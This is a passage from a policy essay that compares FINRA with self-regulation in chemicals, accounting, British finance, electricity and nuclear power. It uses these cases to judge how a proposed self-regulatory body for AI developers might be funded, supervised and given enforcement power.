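FINRA argues that it brings its members' expertise to regulation, does work that no single firm could do, and costs taxpayers nothing. It has about 3,700 employees, nearly as many as the whole SEC. In 2025 they did 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. Michael Selig, who chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told FINRA's conference in May that markets were "too complex, too fast moving and too interconnected" for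 government agencies to oversee alone. He was speaking to a friendly audience, but examination rates give his claim some support. FINRA's routine examinations alone covered about 30% of its members in 2025, while the SEC examined roughly 15% of the investment advisers it oversees in a typical year in the early 2020s.

The SEC could not take over FINRA's work with its present staff, but Congress could fund more staff from industry fees. So the comparison shows how much the government relies on FINRA, but not that a private body does the job better than a well-funded agency would.

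The SEC also has to oversee FINRA, and has done so unevenly. In 1998 GAO recommended that the SEC analyse the penalties that different SROs imposed, and five years later the SEC still had not finished its first analysis. In 2012 GAO found that the SEC had paid little attention to FINRA's governance and executive pay.

GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) was more positive. The SEC had started 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in the three fiscal years to 2023. These covered eight of the ten subjects that Congress had asked GAO to review, and the SEC had looked at the other two separately. It had also adopted GAO's earlier advice to rank its findings by seriousness and set itself targets. One target, for how quickly FINRA fixes major problems, was not tested in fiscal 2023 because the SEC made no findings that were serious enough.

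The public cannot judge what that means, because the SEC had GAO remove the specific findings and the details of the targets. The targets measure how often FINRA agrees to fix a problem, how quickly it does so, and how often the SEC finds something significant in what it chooses to inspect. They do not measure whether brokers treat customers any better. An agency supervising an AI body would have even more reason for secrecy, so Congress should require it to publish at least the number of serious faults it found and how long the body took to correct them.

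### A dozen members in place of 3,000 firms

The best argument for FINRA is that an ordinary agency would struggle to examine 3,000 brokerage firms. That argument hardly applies to AI, because an agency could visit a dozen developers as often as it liked. The case for an AI SRO therefore has to rest on the expertise and speed that Thomas stresses. Having so few developers to oversee would help examiners at an agency or an SRO. A body with 120 examiners could assign ten to each developer all year round, whereas FINRA has little more than one employee of any kind per firm.

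Funding would be harder for an AI body. No small broker can threaten FINRA by withholding its fees, but if a dozen developers paid equal shares, each would provide more than 8% of the AI body's income. FINRA also has a reserve of about $2.3 billion, which began with the sale of its stake in Nasdaq, and it aims to hold at least a year's spending. In 2025 it approved $150 million in rebates to its members, nearly twice what it fined them. A new AI body would start with no reserve, so the several years of funding that Nguyen and colleagues want from developers would help it survive a dispute with its largest contributor.

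FINRA also keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when setting pay. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it may spend them only on purposes such as new technology, training and investor education, and its board or a board committee must approve the spending. An AI body would need this separation even more, because one fine large enough to deter a frontier developer could exceed the body's annual budget. Otherwise, a developer could plausibly claim that the body had fined it to raise money.

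FINRA handles hundreds of cases a year, so its staff can compare penalties, publish guidelines and notice when a rule isn't working. An AI body might decide one or two serious cases a year, each against a company with excellent lawyers and a good claim that its situation was unique. With so few cases to learn from, it would have to set its penalties for skipped tests before the first case arose.

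## Other industries where self-regulation failed, was replaced or held

FINRA has always had the backing of a federal statute and a supervising agency. Self-regulators in five other industries had very different amounts of government backing, so comparing them helps show what that backing adds. The cases were hand-picked, so counting their successes and failures would prove little. They are more useful for showing where the pressure on members came from and what happened when it was missing.

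### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how and by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association avoided expulsions partly because antitrust law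 makes it risky for competitors to punish one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They compared the toxic emissions that each plant must report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

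Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

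A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One plausible reason membership helped safety but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

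The association introduced peer reviews in 1996 and required outside certification from 2005, with renewal every three years (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The certifiers examined companies' management practices, and a company with the right procedures can still pollute.

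The industry's own account is more favorable. In July the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) described members as three times safer than the chemical business overall. The academic studies try to adjust for the kinds of company that join, but this comparison does not.

The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. SAFA's founders could benefit in the same way from a certificate that customers trusted, even if the tests behind it were weak.

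### Accounting

American accountants offered to regulate themselves in 1977, after a run of bribery scandals and bankruptcies led Congress to consider a law. Their professional institute set up a section for firms that audited public companies and a five-member Public Oversight Board to watch over it. About 1,200 firms joined. The profession wrote the auditing standards, and every three years another firm reviewed each member's quality controls.

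The board could criticize but not punish. The profession's own committees handled discipline, but they could not compel anyone to testify, and they postponed cases while lawsuits were pending. Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the penalties had "not been meaningful".

The firms also controlled the board's funding. In January 2000 the SEC announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found, in an internal investigation, more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditors' independence. The board was already preparing, at the SEC's request, to check the other large firms. In May the firms' section refused to pay for the checks, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The five largest firms then agreed to narrower reviews, but by January 2002 the board still did not have the documents it had requested in July 2001. SAFA would have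 the same weakness if its members could withhold money for a particular investigation.

The firms' reviews of one another were a weak substitute. CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SEC staff found major mistakes in reviews of the five largest firms, and that the final assessments often ignored those mistakes. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte found "reasonable assurance" that the quality controls of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had done extra checks because of Enron. But Bowsher told the Senate that review teams did not examine audits under investigation or in litigation, which excluded the audits that mattered most.

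On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new regulator, which he had discussed with the audit firms but not with their existing oversight board. Three days later the board voted to dissolve itself. Congress created the current regulator, the PCAOB, that summer. Firms must now register with the PCAOB to audit public companies. Its funding comes mainly from those companies, so auditors cannot stop an inspection by refusing to pay. The old board's charter had capped its funding at $5.2 million a year unless it won approval for more. The PCAOB, which inspects the firms itself, has a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

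Inspection results for the six largest audit firms improved this year (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), which may reflect a change in either the audits or the inspectors. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was about to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The statute ended the firms' control of their regulator's funding, but it also made the regulator more responsive to whoever is in government.

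### British finance

Britain's self-regulating organisations had much stronger powers on paper. Under the *Financial Services Act 1986*, running an investment business without authorization was a crime, and most firms obtained authorization by joining one of these bodies. There were five at first, each covering part of the industry. They wrote detailed rules and could fine or expel members. The Securities and Investments Board, an industry-funded company to which the government had delegated its powers, oversaw them. The Act provided for revoking a body's recognition and changing its rules to protect investors.

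The Act's main provisions took effect on 29 April 1988. That year the government also began letting employees leave their employers' pension schemes for personal pensions, and it advertised the change. Salespeople working on commission persuaded nurses, teachers and miners to give up schemes that their employers paid into. The Treasury's order on *Reviews of Pensions Business* (2001) covers pensions sold from the day the Act took effect until 30 June 1994, so the bad sales went on for six years under the new system. More than a million people were affected, and firms eventually paid them nearly £12 billion.

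The rules already required suitable advice, so the failure was in enforcing them. Customers might not discover their losses until they retired. Sellers had no reason to report one another because they all earned commission, much as Nasdaq's dealers all gained from wide spreads. The body for independent advisers also had thousands of small members and struggled to raise enough money from them.

A new Labour government decided in 1997 to merge the regulators into the Financial Services Authority, which received its full powers in 2001. Ministers wanted to end what they called City self-regulation, and the pensions scandal was one of their main arguments. They also wanted the merger because banks, insurers and securities firms increasingly did the same business, and because the government was giving the Bank of England control of interest rates and taking banking supervision away from it. The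 Insolvency Service's *Former Sectoral Regulators* lists ten bodies, of which only three were self-regulating organisations and most of the rest were already public.

The single regulator was not clearly better at stopping bad sales. Banks have paid more than £38 billion to customers who bought unsuitable insurance on their loans. They sold many of those policies before the regulator took charge of insurance sales in 2005, but also a great many afterwards. Parliament abolished the regulator in 2013, after the banking crisis.

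### Electricity

The electricity industry comes closest to a before-and-after test, because the same private body has operated both without a statute and with one. American and Canadian power companies formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a blackout in 1965. It was a voluntary organization for more than 30 years, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Explainer*. The industry's engineers wrote standards for running the grid, and companies that ignored them faced no fines.

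Power companies had good reason to comply with voluntary reliability standards, since a failure on one network can spread to the next. But in the 1990s generators began to compete for customers, which made spending on everyone's reliability harder to justify. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that Congress had draft bills for compulsory standards as early as 1998 but did not pass one.

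On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio touched trees that the company had let grow too tall. The alarms in its control room had failed, so its operators did not realize what was happening. The blackout spread to about 40 million people in the United States and 10 million in Canada, T&D World reported. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not penalize it.

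Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to run the new system. NERC still drafts the standards, which become legally binding once FERC approves them, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. The law originally allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

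No North American blackout since 2003 has spread as far as that year's. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that mandatory standards work, because such blackouts were also rare under the voluntary system and power companies have since installed better monitoring equipment.

The new system has a limit, because a body with strong powers can still be slow to write a rule it needs, especially if the rule is expensive for its members. After a freeze in 2011, staff of the commission and NERC recommended that power plants prepare for cold weather, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a similar freeze in Texas disabled power plants and gas equipment. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. NERC adopted enforceable cold-weather standards after the disaster.

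### Nuclear power

People who want an industry to regulate itself usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put INPO's membership at 27. INPO sets performance objectives with the industry's help and sends teams that include employees of other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. The reports are confidential.

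INPO has no legal authority over the utilities (GAO, *Nuclear Regulation*, 1991), but the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and none has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

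It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving researchers no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC also both failed to notice a serious problem in time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

INPO's grades are confidential, so they cannot influence customers and have to work through the people who see them. Chief executives receive the findings in person, and in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay starting one, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Former INPO head James Ellis lists chief executives' involvement first among five reasons for its success. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it received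 more authority after a review by senior executives, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS.

Executives had unusual reasons to worry about one another's plants. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes each reactor's owner contribute if damages from an accident at another American reactor exceed that plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a nuclear power writer who is scathing about the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry created INPO. The utilities also had less to gain by cutting corners, because most sold power in their own territories at prices set by state regulators. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no law makes one developer pay for another's disaster.

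Insurance adds to the pressure because a plant's grade affects how much it pays the industry's collective insurer. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which is plausible, though no utility has tested it. Google could go without insurance, but federal rules require nuclear operators to have it, so part of the insurer's influence comes from the government.

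The rest of the threat comes from the NRC, which can close a plant. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without lasting improvement. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the shutdown. King and Lenox quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and suggest that INPO may have succeeded because of the NRC.

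INPO's voluntary side now faces a harder test with reactor start-ups. Of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April, Camacho reported. Most start-ups have never built a reactor, and one adviser said it was too early to commit. Some will probably join when they need insurance or have a plant to run. The start-ups resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, because they compete with one another and have not spent decades under INPO's inspections.

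Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut its own inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If fear of the NRC helped produce that culture, the cuts are risky. An agency supervising an AI SRO might be tempted to make similar cuts once the SRO appeared to be working. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered an oil-industry version of INPO. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

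### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Source of binding force | Public backstop | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Association membership, with no expulsions in the first decade | Ordinary environmental and safety law, but no agency enforced the codes | 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | No measured cut in pollution, but probably fewer accidents in the early years |
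| Accounting, 1977–2002 | Membership of a professional body | The SEC could press for reviews but did not control the system | About 1,200 firms | The board dissolved itself and Congress replaced it |
| British finance, 1988–2001 | Statute: firms needed authorization to trade | A board with delegated government powers | Thousands of firms | Mass mis-selling, then a single regulator |
| Electricity | Agreement, then statute | None for the standards at first, then the energy commission | More than 1,000 companies today | The 2003 blackout, and none as large since the law changed |
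| Nuclear power | Peer pressure, insurance and shared liability | The NRC, which can close a plant | 27 | No accident like Three Mile Island since |

The number of members alone explains little about why self-regulation worked or failed. Nuclear executives could watch one another more easily because their group was small, but five accounting firms dominated their profession and used that position to obstruct the oversight board. A statute did not guarantee success either, since the British bodies had one and still let bad sales continue for six years.

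Penalties from outside the membership seem to matter more. Andrew King, an economist who studied Responsible Care, concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care added third-party checks in 2005 with little penalty for failing them, and researchers could not find an improvement. SAFA's accredited auditors could also fail to improve compliance if their reports led to no penalty.

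The best evidence for voluntary codes is the chemical industry's accident record, which suggests that a code can change behaviour without penalties when accidents are expensive for the company itself. An AI code might work the same way for a fault that leaks customers' data. But the harm from a pathogen made with a model's help would fall mostly on outsiders, as pollution does, and the chemical industry's code has had no comparable success with pollution.
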